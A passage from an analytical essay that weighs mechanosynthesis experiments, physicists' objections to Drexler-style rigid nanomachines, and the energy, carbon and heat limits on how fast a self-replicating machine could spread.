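An STM image does not identify the elements in it, so the new features might not be carbon pairs. The team's evidence is simulated images and changes in how the tool images the terrace after the transfer. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) report another way to make the same structures in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*. They put small hydrocarbon molecules on silicon and used electrons to knock off the hydrogen atoms. What remained took three shapes, which they could convert into one another but not back into the original molecule, as expected if all three were carbon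 pairs. This makes the identification more convincing, although both teams work for the same company.

### Changing the tool

The hydrogen coating matters a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, and it left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. On coated silicon, the two exposed atoms are almost the only places where the carbon can bond, but on bare silicon it can bond in many more. The team could plan sequences of only about five steps. If each step succeeded 54 per cent of the time, all five would succeed about one time in 20.

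Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool so that it would always pull silicon out. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the head more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and in all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms one after another.

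The trials at 77 K are the best evidence that such reactions don't depend on extreme cold. Thermal energy at 77 K is nearly 20 times what it is at 4 K, and going up to room temperature raises it by only another factor of four. But this reaction is easy to get right, because each bond holding the silicon in place is about half as strong as the bonds inside the tool.

A step that succeeds in all of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion times would take about three billion trials without a failure, or 5,700 years at one trial a minute.

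### How errors add up

The table brings together the company's main counts.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom from anywhere | 4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Remove it from the chosen spot | 4 K | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
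| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

Making the two side-by-side chains takes the four steps from the prepared site onwards. If the steps are independent, all four succeed about 70 per cent of the time (0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844). If every step had a 93 per cent success rate, ten steps would all succeed 48 per cent of the time, and a hundred steps 0.07 per cent.

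An even chance of completing a billion steps without a mistake requires an error rate below about 0.7 per billion steps. At two atoms per step, a billion steps would build a diamond cube only about a fifth of a micrometre on a side. The best-tested carbon step fails about 7 per cent of the time, roughly 100 million times the allowed rate.

These figures apply only if no mistakes are corrected. But inverted-mode STM lets the experimenters inspect the site after every step, and they have begun to make repairs. In one case the silicon-removing tool dislodged a second atom, which stayed loose on the surface. The team picked up the loose atom with another tool and ended with the pattern it wanted.

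Suppose a step works with probability p, and the experimenter can find and undo a failure with probability r and then try again. The chance that the step eventually works is

p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

If each attempt at a step has a 93 per cent chance of success, and 90 per cent of failures can be undone and the step retried, a hundred-step sequence succeeds 47 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent without retries. If 99 per cent of failures can be undone, it succeeds 93 per cent of the time. Retrying adds little work, since the average step needs fewer than 1.1 attempts.

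Repair can therefore make a mediocre reaction usable, but only if the repair itself is extremely reliable. For even odds of completing a billion steps at the same p, no more than about one failure in 110 million could go unrepaired. The company has shown that some repairs are possible but has not published a figure for r. Some mistakes will also be much harder to repair than a loose atom on a flat surface. The tool that broke during the hydrogen trials damaged so much of the coating that the team had to coat the probe again. In a solid object, later layers would bury any mistake the first inspection missed, and an STM could no longer detect it.

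Another approach is to build small blocks, test them and discard the bad ones. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, getting ten good ten-step blocks would take about 21 attempts. Completing the same hundred steps in one piece would take about 1,400. This is one attraction of Drexler's factory, which joins small blocks into larger ones. But the approach depends on reactions that join finished blocks reliably, and the company has not yet demonstrated any.

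### Smalley's objections after the experiments

These experiments count most strongly against the fat-fingers objection. One tool faces one surface, and during the reaction the probe moves along a single line, towards the tool and back. Bonds hold the other atoms in place, as Drexler's side had said in 2001. The experiments also count against Smalley's later argument that pushing two molecules together would mostly produce the wrong reaction, at least for the few reactions tested.

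Smalley was partly right about sticky fingers, since on bare silicon the tool failed to release its pair of carbon atoms nearly half the time. But preparing the site raised the success rate to 93 per cent, and changing the tool's structure made it hold on every time, as the team wanted when removing silicon. Designers can therefore adjust how firmly a tool holds on. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay in a cryonics publication, concludes that in these limited systems both finger problems were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". That judgement is fair, although the publication's readers have reasons to hope for molecular repair.

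The company's experiments use neither the enzymes nor the water that Smalley thought precise chemistry required. They also go further than the earlier biphenyl synthesis, which depended on injected electrons, because the transfer itself happens at zero voltage. The company still uses voltage to remove the iodine from the tool and usually to prepare the site.

His claim about the short list still holds. The company has shown that a tool can remove hydrogen and silicon atoms from silicon, place a pair of carbon atoms on silicon, and add a second pair to the first. Those operations alone are not enough to build a machine. The company's longest carbon chain has four atoms, and it has not made even a small piece of diamond. Biostasis, citing conference abstracts, reports that the next step is to place carbon groups with hydrogen attached. Some of these groups have two different ends, so the tool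 will have to control their orientation as well as their position.

The experiments also leave out one part of Drexler's cycle, recharging the spent tool. The company uses each tool molecule once and then moves on to another. This works for 18 atoms because one surface holds many such molecules, but a billion steps would require a billion fresh tools or a way to recharge used ones.

The apparatus works at less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. A nanofactory could also have a vacuum inside it, so this is not a serious objection to Drexler's design, and the cold might become less necessary as the reactions improve. Speed is a bigger problem. The microscope does one operation at a time and stops to take an image after each attempt. Even if it placed a carbon pair every minute, it would need about 170,000 years to place as many atoms as there are in a cubic micrometre of diamond. Drexler's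 answer was to use enormous numbers of tiny arms, but here a large laboratory instrument does the work of a single arm and is nowhere near able to copy itself.

### How far to trust the results

All these laboratory results from 2025 and 2026 come from one company's preprints, and several of the authors have been committed to the idea for decades. The Canadian government and the company's owner paid for the work. Blue and colleagues disclose that they have filed patents and that the company hopes to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. They keep the data private as company property, though academics may ask for it.

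Thanabalasingam (2026), *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, a talk for a Canadian physics congress in June, listed the first paper as "submitted for peer review". Blue and colleagues used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to simulate reviewers' comments on their paper, which may have improved the text but does not replace review by a sceptical surface scientist. Biostasis still listed independent replication as an open question.

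There are still good reasons to take the work seriously. Other laboratories had already moved silicon atoms mechanically in 2003 and 2008, so the basic claim is not surprising. Cowie and colleagues cite an earlier example of an individual mechanosynthetic step, a 2023 paper by Bothra and colleagues on using a carbon radical fixed to a surface to transfer single gold atoms. The company's papers report off-target hits, broken tools and images that the researchers cannot explain, which a team trying only to impress investors might have left out. Blue and colleagues give the full chemical recipe for the redesigned tool, so another laboratory with a suitable microscope could try to repeat the experiment.

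The exact success rates deserve more caution than the reactions. The researchers choose molecules that already give a good image, and they count a carbon step only once its starting structure is in place. That is sensible for studying a reaction, but a factory would also have to cope with bad tools and bad sites, so its overall success rate could be well below 93 per cent a step even if every number in the preprints is correct.

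## Whether rigid nanomachines could work outside a vacuum

Some of the best-informed critics accept that chemists can position molecules but doubt that anyone could build working machinery this way, especially machinery that has to survive in air, water or blood. The carbon experiments of Cowie and colleagues do not resolve this doubt, because the team worked at 4 K in a vacuum and built nothing with moving parts.

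Richard Jones set out the main case in *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World in 2004. He argued that pictures of tiny submarines cruising through the bloodstream look absurd to a scientist because the artists have shrunk an ordinary machine, although physics works out very differently at that size.

### A submarine the size of a bacterium

Drag matters far more to small objects than to large ones. The Reynolds number measures an object's inertia relative to the drag of the fluid around it. For a submarine 100 metres long moving at 10 metres per second, it is about a billion. For a submarine one micrometre long moving at 10 micrometres per second, it is about one hundred-thousandth. If the small submarine's engine stopped, it would coast for about 0.002 nm, roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom.

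Water molecules also hit the submarine from all sides, which causes Brownian motion. The collisions would push it about its own length in a random direction every second, and it would lose its heading in about the same time. Smaller things move around even more. A loose part 10 nm across would drift its own width in about a microsecond, the time Drexler allows for one cycle of an arm.

Surfaces are also very sticky at this scale. Suppose two flat surfaces attract each other with an energy of 0.1 joules per square metre, a moderate value. Separating a 10 nm by 10 nm patch of contact then takes 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or about 2,400 kT, so thermal motion would never pull the surfaces apart. Jones expects the submarine to stick to the first surface it meets.

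Cells cope with random motion and stickiness by using them. A bacterium doesn't need conveyor belts to move proteins, because a typical protein drifts across the cell in a few hundredths of a second. Protein chains fold because thermal motion shakes them through many shapes until the parts that attract each other meet. Jones thinks Drexler's machines would work against these effects.

His argument limits what we can infer from the existence of cells. Freitas and Merkle recall that critics once claimed thermal noise made all molecular machines impossible, and that this claim lost support when people pointed to the machines in living things. Jones agrees with that reply. In a 2005 debate at Nottingham, he called biological machines "a tremendous existence proof" of radical nanotechnology, and then asked whether they proved Drexler's version feasible. Biological machines exploit thermal noise,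 so they are little evidence that Drexler's machines, which would have to resist it, could work.

But a submarine is also a poor model of a nanofactory. A sealed factory has no water inside to slow the parts down, and a frame stops them from drifting away, so only thermal vibration and stickiness remain as problems. To show that the factory would fail, Jones needed objections that apply inside it.

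### Inside the sealed box

He supplied them after the debate, in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He described the list as his referee's report on a hypothetical $50 million proposal to develop the technology. He would reject the proposal but award $2 million for preliminary studies.

Jones accepts Drexler's method of calculating thermal jitter, but points out that *Nanosystems* applied it to only one design, the arm. In a set of gears, the axles, bearings and mounts all shake too, but the simulations Jones had seen held the mounts still. Defenders reply that probe microscopes have positioned atoms at room temperature for decades. This shows that heat does not make precise positioning impossible, but it is weak evidence about gears, because such a microscope has a large, solid support and no tiny parts that must mesh.

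Surface atoms pose another challenge because they lack some of their neighbours and may shift to compensate. In a cube of 1,000 atoms, ten along each edge, 488 are on the surface. On the clean silicon that Blue, Ahmed and colleagues use as a build site, for example, the top atoms lean together in pairs, so the pattern repeats every two atoms in one direction instead of every one. Jones notes that some small diamond clusters end up with a coat of graphite-like carbon.

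The usual remedy is to cap the surface with hydrogen. Adamantane, a capped piece of the diamond lattice with ten carbon atoms, can melt at 270 °C and crystallise again undamaged. But adamantane is compact and its bonds are relaxed. Jones expects more trouble with the many proposed gears and bearings that have bent bonds and odd shapes.

A part does not have to be in its most stable form, as long as it changes slowly enough. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure. If the atoms at a weak spot have 10¹² chances per second to rearrange, and the energy barrier is 1.15 eV (45 kT at room temperature), the spot will last about a year at room temperature. At 127 °C it would last about five minutes. The stability of the parts therefore depends on how hot the machine gets, and thus on friction.

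Jones agrees that clean diamond should slide easily, especially if the atoms of the two surfaces do not line up. However, where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with simulations, such as one by Harrison and colleagues in 1992, he found the estimates "much too low". He does not give a corrected figure, but friction could produce a lot of heat in Drexler's factory, which would place about 1.4 × 10²² atoms per second. If friction dissipated 10⁻¹⁸ joules per atom placed, less than twice the energy of a carbon–carbon bond, the factory's arms, which weigh a little over 2 grams in total, would give off 14 kilowatts of heat.

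Running the arms more slowly might solve this. If drag is proportional to speed, a hundred times as many arms running at a hundredth of the speed would produce the same output and only 140 watts of heat. If the surfaces catch and slip, each cycle will lose about the same energy at any speed, and slowing down will not help. Only experiments or good simulations of particular bearings can show which kind of friction they would have.

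The factory also needs a motor. Drexler's design works like a Van de Graaff generator run backwards, and electrons reach it by tunnelling across a narrow gap. Tunnelling current typically falls about tenfold for every 0.1 nm added to the gap, so a jitter of 0.02 nm changes the current by a factor of about 1.6. A motor could probably tolerate that, because it responds to the average current. The materials are a harder problem. The design needs different conducting materials close together, and Jones doubts that such small pieces of metal would keep their surfaces intact.

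### Keeping the air out

A bare reactive site will bond to almost anything that touches it. In ordinary air, molecules hit a 0.1-square-nanometre site about 280 million times per second, or hundreds of times during one cycle of a nanomachine's arm. At a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, they hit it about once an hour.

A chamber a micrometre across would nearly always be empty at that pressure. But if a stray molecule got in, it would hit any given site about twelve times a second until something captured it. If a designer lined 1 per cent of the wall with a trap that bonded to whatever hit it, the molecule would have only about a 1 in 600,000 chance of hitting a particular site before the trap caught it.

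Such a trap eventually fills up, so the number of stray molecules that come in with the raw materials is crucial. Jones calls this the feed-through problem, and says that anyone who has worked with a vacuum system knows that the trouble starts where things pass through the wall. A hole big enough to admit acetylene, a likely raw material, would also admit water, whose molecules are smaller. Cells have selective pumps, but Jones argues that these work because they are flexible, and that cells can tolerate some mistakes.

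When a commenter suggested a filter that was 100 per cent effective, Jones replied that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation. To keep the concentration of a contaminant at c₁ inside when it is c₂ outside, a machine must spend at least

E = kT ln(c₂/c₁)

on each molecule it removes. As c₁ approaches zero, the energy needed becomes infinite. This is a physical limit in the full sense, and it applies to every possible design.

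The law also hardly constrains a factory, because the minimum energy needed grows only with the logarithm of the purity ratio. Keeping the inside a trillion times cleaner than the outside takes at least 28 kT per molecule removed, and the energy of one carbon–carbon bond would in principle be enough for a factor of 10⁶¹. The law rules out a perfect filter, but a factory needs only a very good one. Four filters in a row, each letting through one wrong molecule in a thousand, would let through one in a trillion if their mistakes were independent.

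Jones wanted to see a molecular design for even one such filter made of rigid parts. In the Foresight Institute interview *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he said people had made "not a great deal" of progress on his challenges. Some work on stability, noise and friction had stopped around 2008, and he knew of none on the motor or the sealed interior.

### How much freedom a designer has

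Many of the replies to Jones depend on designers being able to choose another shape or material when they meet an obstacle. Philip Moriarty doubted that they would have so many options. In late 2004 he sent an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that took Drexler's proposals seriously, and their correspondence grew to 56 pages.

Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* describes how the debate between Moriarty and Phoenix began. Freitas had proposed growing a diamond handle on a tool molecule lying on a surface. The handle had to widen upwards, like an upside-down pyramid. Moriarty objected that physics determines the shape of a growing crystal, and that nobody had grown one with this shape. Phoenix replied that Freitas had also proposed pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule. But Freitas had written that this would give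 poor control over the tool's position, orientation and stiffness.

Jones thought the exchange was typical of Drexler's followers, who tended to answer that "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". He argued that each failure takes them further from a system that can make any stable arrangement of atoms.

Another dispute concerned a reaction in *Nanosystems* in which two tools approach at right angles and work on atoms a few tenths of a nanometre apart. On Soft Machines, Moriarty wrote that even tips with a radius of 1 nm would get in each other's way. The geometry supports him, because if the target atoms are 0.3 nm apart, the centres of two round tips of that size would be 1.6 nm apart, and they must be at least 2 nm apart for the tips not to overlap. The tips would fit only if their radius were below about 0.4 nm.

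Hal Finney answered that the reaction belonged to a mature technology, and that Moriarty should not judge it by the tips available at the time. Moriarty replied that surface physics would constrain the shape of any tip, whether people made it now or in thirty years.

Later experiments support Phoenix's general point that there might be another way. It took twenty years, but the Canadian company's ready-made tool molecules work without an upside-down pyramid or a broken tip. Moriarty's objection to the two-tool reaction still stands, since the company's experiments use one tool at a time.

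In *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (2005), Moriarty called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms or molecules a "demonstrably valid" concept, but argued that it could work only for a narrow range of materials. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he thought Drexler's choice of material in *Nanosystems* was "careful and clever", but could not see why people claimed that the scheme would extend to nearly all other materials.

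This is a good argument against a machine that can make anything. A narrow range of materials might still be enough to build a dangerous machine, just as Smalley's short list of reactions might be, but nobody has shown that the motor and filters could also be made from hydrogen-capped diamond.

### A chemist's list of objections

In 2023 a blogger with a good knowledge of chemistry gave an objection to each advantage that people claim nanobots have over cells. The blogger argued that a self-replicating machine needs water, organic molecules and flexible enzymes, so anyone who tried to design something better than a cell would end up with something very like one.

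The list includes metal parts. Metals such as aluminium form a skin of oxide in air or water. A machine that built a piece of aluminium atom by atom would expose every atom in turn and end up with a lump of oxide. Air molecules hit surfaces so often that this objection holds for any machine that builds in the open, but a machine that builds in a vacuum could avoid the problem.

The blogger also rejects the vacuum, arguing that parts in a dry interior would clump together, gas would leak in with the raw materials, and pumping it out would take too much energy for the machine to compete with cells. Clumping is a serious problem for loose parts, but Drexler's parts are attached to a frame. The energy argument is also doubtful. Suppose the machine used 28 kT for every molecule it took in. A cell gets about 20 kT from each molecule of its fuel, ATP, and uses roughly four of them, or about 80 kT,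 to add one amino acid to a protein. Real pumps would waste some energy, but they would have to be very wasteful for their energy use to rule them out.

A third objection is that nobody knows how to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperatures, so a machine with a diamond shell could not open the shell to divide. But it would not need to divide, because a factory can build another without taking its own walls apart. However, a sealed box cannot build something as large as itself inside unless its walls expand. It could pass finished blocks out through an airlock and join them outside. A desktop factory could do this in a clean room, but a machine in the wild could not, because the blocks would be exposed to dirt and water.

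The blogger mainly objects to the positioning arm, arguing that a rigid arm cannot detect whether a reaction has happened, so it needs a flexible, enzyme-like tip, which would shake too much to place anything accurately. The tools that Cowie and colleagues used are evidence against this, since they are stiff molecules that transfer their carbon without working like enzymes. But the team used a laboratory microscope to detect the reactions, and nobody has built a detector small enough for a nanomachine.

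The blogger adds that the machine would still need enzymes to make its fuel and building blocks, so the arms would do little except make more arms. This objection is strong against a machine that uses only sunlight and air, because it would have to turn carbon dioxide into reactive fragments in about a cubic micrometre. Cells are the only known systems that do complex chemistry of this kind in so small a space.

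### Laws, materials and verdicts

The blogger also considers whether a superintelligence might find something missing from the list, and responds by asking what would happen if it found a way to travel faster than light, or a unicorn that granted wishes. The comparison is unfair because well-tested physical law rules out faster-than-light travel but not a better bearing. The blogger's confidence that no solution exists is an expert verdict, the fourth grade of "impossible".

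IEEE Spectrum made a similar mistake when it published an essay by Jones in 2008. The magazine claimed on its contents page that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*. Jones saw no such violation in Drexler's proposals, and had written on his blog that there was no proof they could not work.

His worries about friction, rearranging surfaces and metal parts are about materials. They would belong in the second grade if someone showed that no available substance would work, but nobody has. The filter and the wild machine's chemistry belong in the third grade because nobody knows how to build them. Only the objection about perfect separation rests directly on a physical law, and no machine needs perfect separation.

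The objections are still not trivial. At the Nottingham debate, the physicist Laurence Eaves complained that proponents kept saying this or that problem would not be a showstopper, and said, "I don't see any show-starters." Even the Nanofactory Collaboration, which is working towards diamond-based factories, added Moriarty's and Jones's concerns to its list of unsolved problems.

### Whether cells are close to the best possible

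Jones argues that evolution has fitted life so well to the physics of small things that people will find it very hard to make anything better, and should therefore stop worrying about grey goo. This argument would cover even designs nobody has thought of.

There is good evidence that some parts of the cell work close to physical limits. The fastest enzymes process molecules about as quickly as diffusion delivers them, so a better enzyme could hardly work faster. The rotary motor that makes ATP turns nearly all the energy it receives into useful work.

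Other parts look much less impressive. Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, handles only a few molecules per second and takes up oxygen instead about a quarter of the time. The blogger regards some of the cell's central chemical pathways as optimal, but claims to have designed a more efficient way to capture carbon dioxide. Crops, which also have to build themselves, typically store 1 or 2 per cent of the energy in sunlight, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20 per cent into electricity.

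There is no reason to think that cells are near the limit for strength, heat resistance or signal speed. Signals travel about two million times faster in a copper cable than in the fastest nerves, which carry them at about 100 metres per second.

Evolution has also produced only a tiny fraction of the possible proteins. Perhaps 10⁴⁰ microbes have ever lived. If each had made a new protein 100 amino acids long, they would have made about one in 10⁹⁰ of the possible sequences. This does not prove that much better proteins exist, since a great many sequences may do the same job equally well. But chemists have designed enzymes for reactions that no known natural enzyme performs.

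Jones acknowledges that to settle the question we would need to know how many times life began and which alternatives failed, and nobody knows either. His conclusion that he would be "very surprised if we can do better" is again an expert's judgment.

The claim is most convincing for self-replication in water, at ordinary temperatures, using whatever materials are nearby. Even at this task, newcomers can outcompete the organisms already living in a place, as rabbits did after settlers released them in Australia. A machine could also be dangerous without reproducing better than algae, as long as it reproduced well enough to do harm.

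An AI's nanotechnology might not have to be rigid. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a LessWrong post, reads Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as shorthand for combining diamondoid and biological nanotechnology, for example in redesigned cells that use diamond or carbon nanotubes. Jones thinks engineering with the parts of living things is the most likely way to get radical nanotechnology soon. His objections to Drexler's machines therefore don't apply to an AI that started with cells.

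## How fast a self-replicating machine could spread

If somebody built a self-replicator that worked in the open, whether by Drexler's route or by starting with cells, the danger would depend a good deal on its doubling time. Known physics limits that time in several ways, but most of these limits still allow it to be short.

### A billion atoms at a million a second

Freitas and Merkle reprint the calculation from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* that made replicators famous. Drexler estimated that a replicator's arms, tape reader, chemical processors and simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, which he rounded up to a billion to be safe. A machine that places a million atoms per second would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours, the population would have doubled 36 times, giving 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, machines.

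If made of carbon, those 69 billion machines would weigh little more than a milligram. Drexler added that the growing population would weigh a ton in less than a day, which is correct, since that takes 65 doublings, or 18 hours. After 38 hours it would outweigh the Earth, so something would have to stop the growth well before then.

Some of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. If half of all copies failed, there would be about 2 million machines after ten hours instead of 69 billion, but their total mass would still reach a tonne in 31 hours. Even a 50% success rate would require far fewer errors than today's experiments achieve. Small changes in copying speed also have large effects on the count. In a later retelling that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler put the copying time at under 15 minutes and got trillions of machines in little more than ten hours.

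The calculation depends mainly on the assumption that every copy can get what it needs. Drexler's machine floats in a bottle of chemicals that supply its fuel and ingredients. If the bottle holds a kilogram of chemicals, the machines use them up after 55 doublings, or about 15 hours. Outside the bottle, a machine would have to find its ingredients and process them.

Crowding can also end exponential growth early. Machines in the middle of a dense patch have only other machines around them, so the patch grows only at its edge. If the edge advances at a steady speed, a patch ten times as old covers only a hundred times the area.

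### The heat of making a copy

Thermodynamics would give the most general limit, since it applies to any machine made of anything. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a minimum for the heat that a self-replicator must release. (The journal version came out in 2013.) He started from the fact that the laws governing molecules work equally well in reverse. If a process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, its exact reverse is less likely by a factor of exp(−Q/kT). England averaged this over all the microscopic ways in which one bacterium in a broth can become two, and obtained

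Q/kT + ΔS ≥ −ln p

Here ΔS is the change in the entropy of the cells and broth, in units of k, and p is the probability that, in one division time, two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and the food the other grew from. The smaller p is, the more heat the forward process must release.

Nobody can measure p for a bacterium, so England looked for something more likely that he could estimate. He chose the spontaneous breaking of every peptide bond, the link between neighbouring amino acids in a protein. He counted two cells falling apart in this way, because the surviving cell would probably divide in the meantime and one of its daughters would have to go too. This gives

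Q/kT ≥ 2n ln(nτ/t) − ΔS

where n is the number of peptide bonds in the cell, τ is how long one typically lasts and t is the division time. For *E. coli*, England used 1.6 billion bonds, 600 years and 20 minutes. The first term then comes to 75 kT per bond, and he allowed at most another 10 kT for the entropy term. The real bacterium releases 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum. (The figures that Kolchinsky quotes from the journal version put the ratio nearer five.)

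This limit hardly restricts speed, even though it looks tight for living things, because the minimum heat depends only on the logarithm of the division time. A cell that divided in one second instead of 20 minutes would have to release only about 14 kT more heat per bond, an increase of roughly a sixth. If the bonds lasted a billion times longer, as they might in a diamond-like machine, the minimum would rise by only about half.

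The limit may be weaker still. The published form of England's result is

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Δs is the total entropy produced in making one copy, g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies and δ is the rate at which each one decays. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that this does not connect heat with growth and decay at all, because δ has to be the rate at which replicators turn back into their exact raw materials.

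He argues that because a replicator speeds up the making of copies, it must also speed up the reverse reaction, in which two copies become one copy and raw material. In the simplest case, two copies must meet for this to happen, so the rate grows with the square of the population rather than staying fixed per replicator. Copies might also revert by themselves at a fixed rate, but if most of them disappeared that way, raw materials would also have to form new copies by themselves faster than existing copies made them, and the process would not be replication.

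Real replicators die by turning into something else, and no law links how fast they do so to the heat released by copying. About one *E. coli* in 2,000 dies per generation. Kolchinsky finds that if δ is that death rate, a bacterium must release at least 7.6 kT of heat to copy itself. This is less than the energy from one molecule of ATP, and the bacterium actually releases tens of billions of times more.

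England's treatment of DNA shows how much the choice of δ matters. He concluded that thermodynamics prohibits a DNA version of a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour. Because DNA is far more durable, he calculated that the DNA version would have to release about 16 kilocalories per mole, but the reaction supplies only about 10. The prohibition does not follow, because he used the rate at which water breaks the molecules, which is not the reverse of copying. For RNA, experimenters have seen the true reverse run as fast as one unit per minute, whereas breakage by water takes about four years.

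The underlying relation between heat and irreversibility is sound, but it does not rule out a fast replicator. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives the relation in a different way and finds that it rests on serious physical ideas.

### A film that lives on sunlight

Energy supply is a more practical limit. Imagine a thin film of replicators spread over the ground and powered by the sun. If the film has mass m per square metre, takes energy E per kilogram to build, and captures power P per square metre, its doubling time is

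t = mE/P

For illustration, suppose the machines form a layer of 2 grams per square metre, about a micrometre thick. If building them takes 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram and 20 watts per square metre is available, roughly a tenth of average sunlight, then doubling takes 200,000 joules per square metre and 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. None of these inputs is a measurement of a real machine, so they are worth varying.

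| Mass (g/m²) | Energy to build (MJ/kg) | Power captured (W/m²) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 32 minutes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 28 hours |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 28 hours |
| 100 | 19 | 2 | 11 days |

The 100 MJ is Drexler's estimate for a process not specifically designed to save energy, and he thought 0.1 MJ was possible in theory. The 19 MJ is the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Foresight Institute suggests that building a product should take about as much energy as burning the same mass of wood or coal releases. The last row roughly describes a leaf, so the formula gives sensible answers for plants. The ten-second figure is unrealistic because the film could not collect its carbon that fast.

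Freitas, whose 2000 paper is still the most detailed study of how replicators might spread, made a similar estimate for sunlit machines floating in the air. He got 3 to 15 hours for a machine with a radius of one micrometre.

Exponential growth lasts only while each new machine has its own sunlight. Freitas calls the end of this phase the "opacity brake". In his example, the floating machines completely shade the Earth once they weigh 1.4 billion tonnes in total. By then they have used about 0.2 per cent of the carbon in the atmosphere. After that they can add only a constant 140,000 tonnes per second, because more machines do not catch more light.

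The slowdown would come much too late to save anyone. A single machine a micrometre across would need 88 doublings to produce the illustrative film covering the planet, which would take 11 days at three hours per doubling. Spreading by wind would take longer. Freitas estimates that replicators released in one place would need about a month to reach the whole globe at 10 metres per second. That time would be shorter if growth began in many places, and he does not rely on it as a limit.

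### Carbon and other scarce ingredients

Carbon is plentiful on Earth, but at today's level of carbon dioxide a cubic metre of air contains only about 0.2 grams of it. If the film is 62 per cent carbon, the share Freitas assumes for his airborne machines, each doubling uses the carbon in the lowest six metres of air, and the wind has to bring more. Freitas calculated that a floating machine would wait less than a second for enough nitrogen and oxygen to hit it, but 12,300 seconds, or about three and a half hours, for enough carbon. Carbon therefore limits the speed of replication about as much as sunlight does.

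Shortages of other elements could slow replication more. Drexler's published parts contain about 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2 per cent in the human body. Freitas calculates that a machine of that composition, feeding on living things, might copy itself up to 41 times more slowly because it would have to collect enough sulphur. A shortage of iron similarly limits plankton growth in much of the open ocean. This material limit applies only to those designs, since a machine of another composition might not need the scarce element.

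Replicators might cover the Earth's surface, but they could not consume the planet's interior using only the energy available in rock. Freitas puts the power from natural radioactivity at less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas nanomachine designs typically need at least 100,000 watts.

### Waste heat from fast growth

Machines that ate living matter would not have to wait for the sun. Vegetation on land holds roughly 100 MJ per square metre, about ten times what visible sunlight delivers in a clear eight-hour day. But machines that burn this fuel heat their surroundings, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Freitas used the standard law for radiation from a warm surface:

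P_sun + P_machines = 4πR²εσT⁴

The amount of heat the Earth radiates depends on its radius, its average temperature and how well its surface radiates. The machines could release about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times all human energy use, while keeping the warming to 4 °C. Freitas then asked how long the last doubling would take if the machines consumed the biosphere (everything alive) without exceeding a given temperature.

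| Average temperature of the Earth | At 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The heat limit turns exponential growth into linear growth. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines double every 100 seconds, use 100 MJ per kilogram and keep the planet at 27 °C. They reach the heat limit when they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things. Their total output cannot rise after that, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings take around seven months.

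The paper's headline figure of 20 months is probably too long even on Freitas's own assumptions. The 100 MJ is per kilogram of finished machine, but he multiplied it by the mass of the whole biosphere. By his count only 23 per cent of that mass is carbon, so the machines could weigh at most about a quarter as much as the biosphere. Counting heat only for the machines that get built would cut the estimate to between four and five months. This is consistent with Freitas's estimate that burning the entire biosphere would release 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat assumed in the 20-month figure.

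The 100 MJ figure itself is a bigger problem. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that Drexler's estimate was for systems where saving energy was not a main aim, whereas anyone designing a replicator to avoid detection would have every reason to save it. Plants use only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. At 10 MJ, Finney noted, the seven months would fall to about three weeks. He also found the 20-month scenario absurd, since it assumes the machines could consume most of life on Earth while people noticed only the warming.

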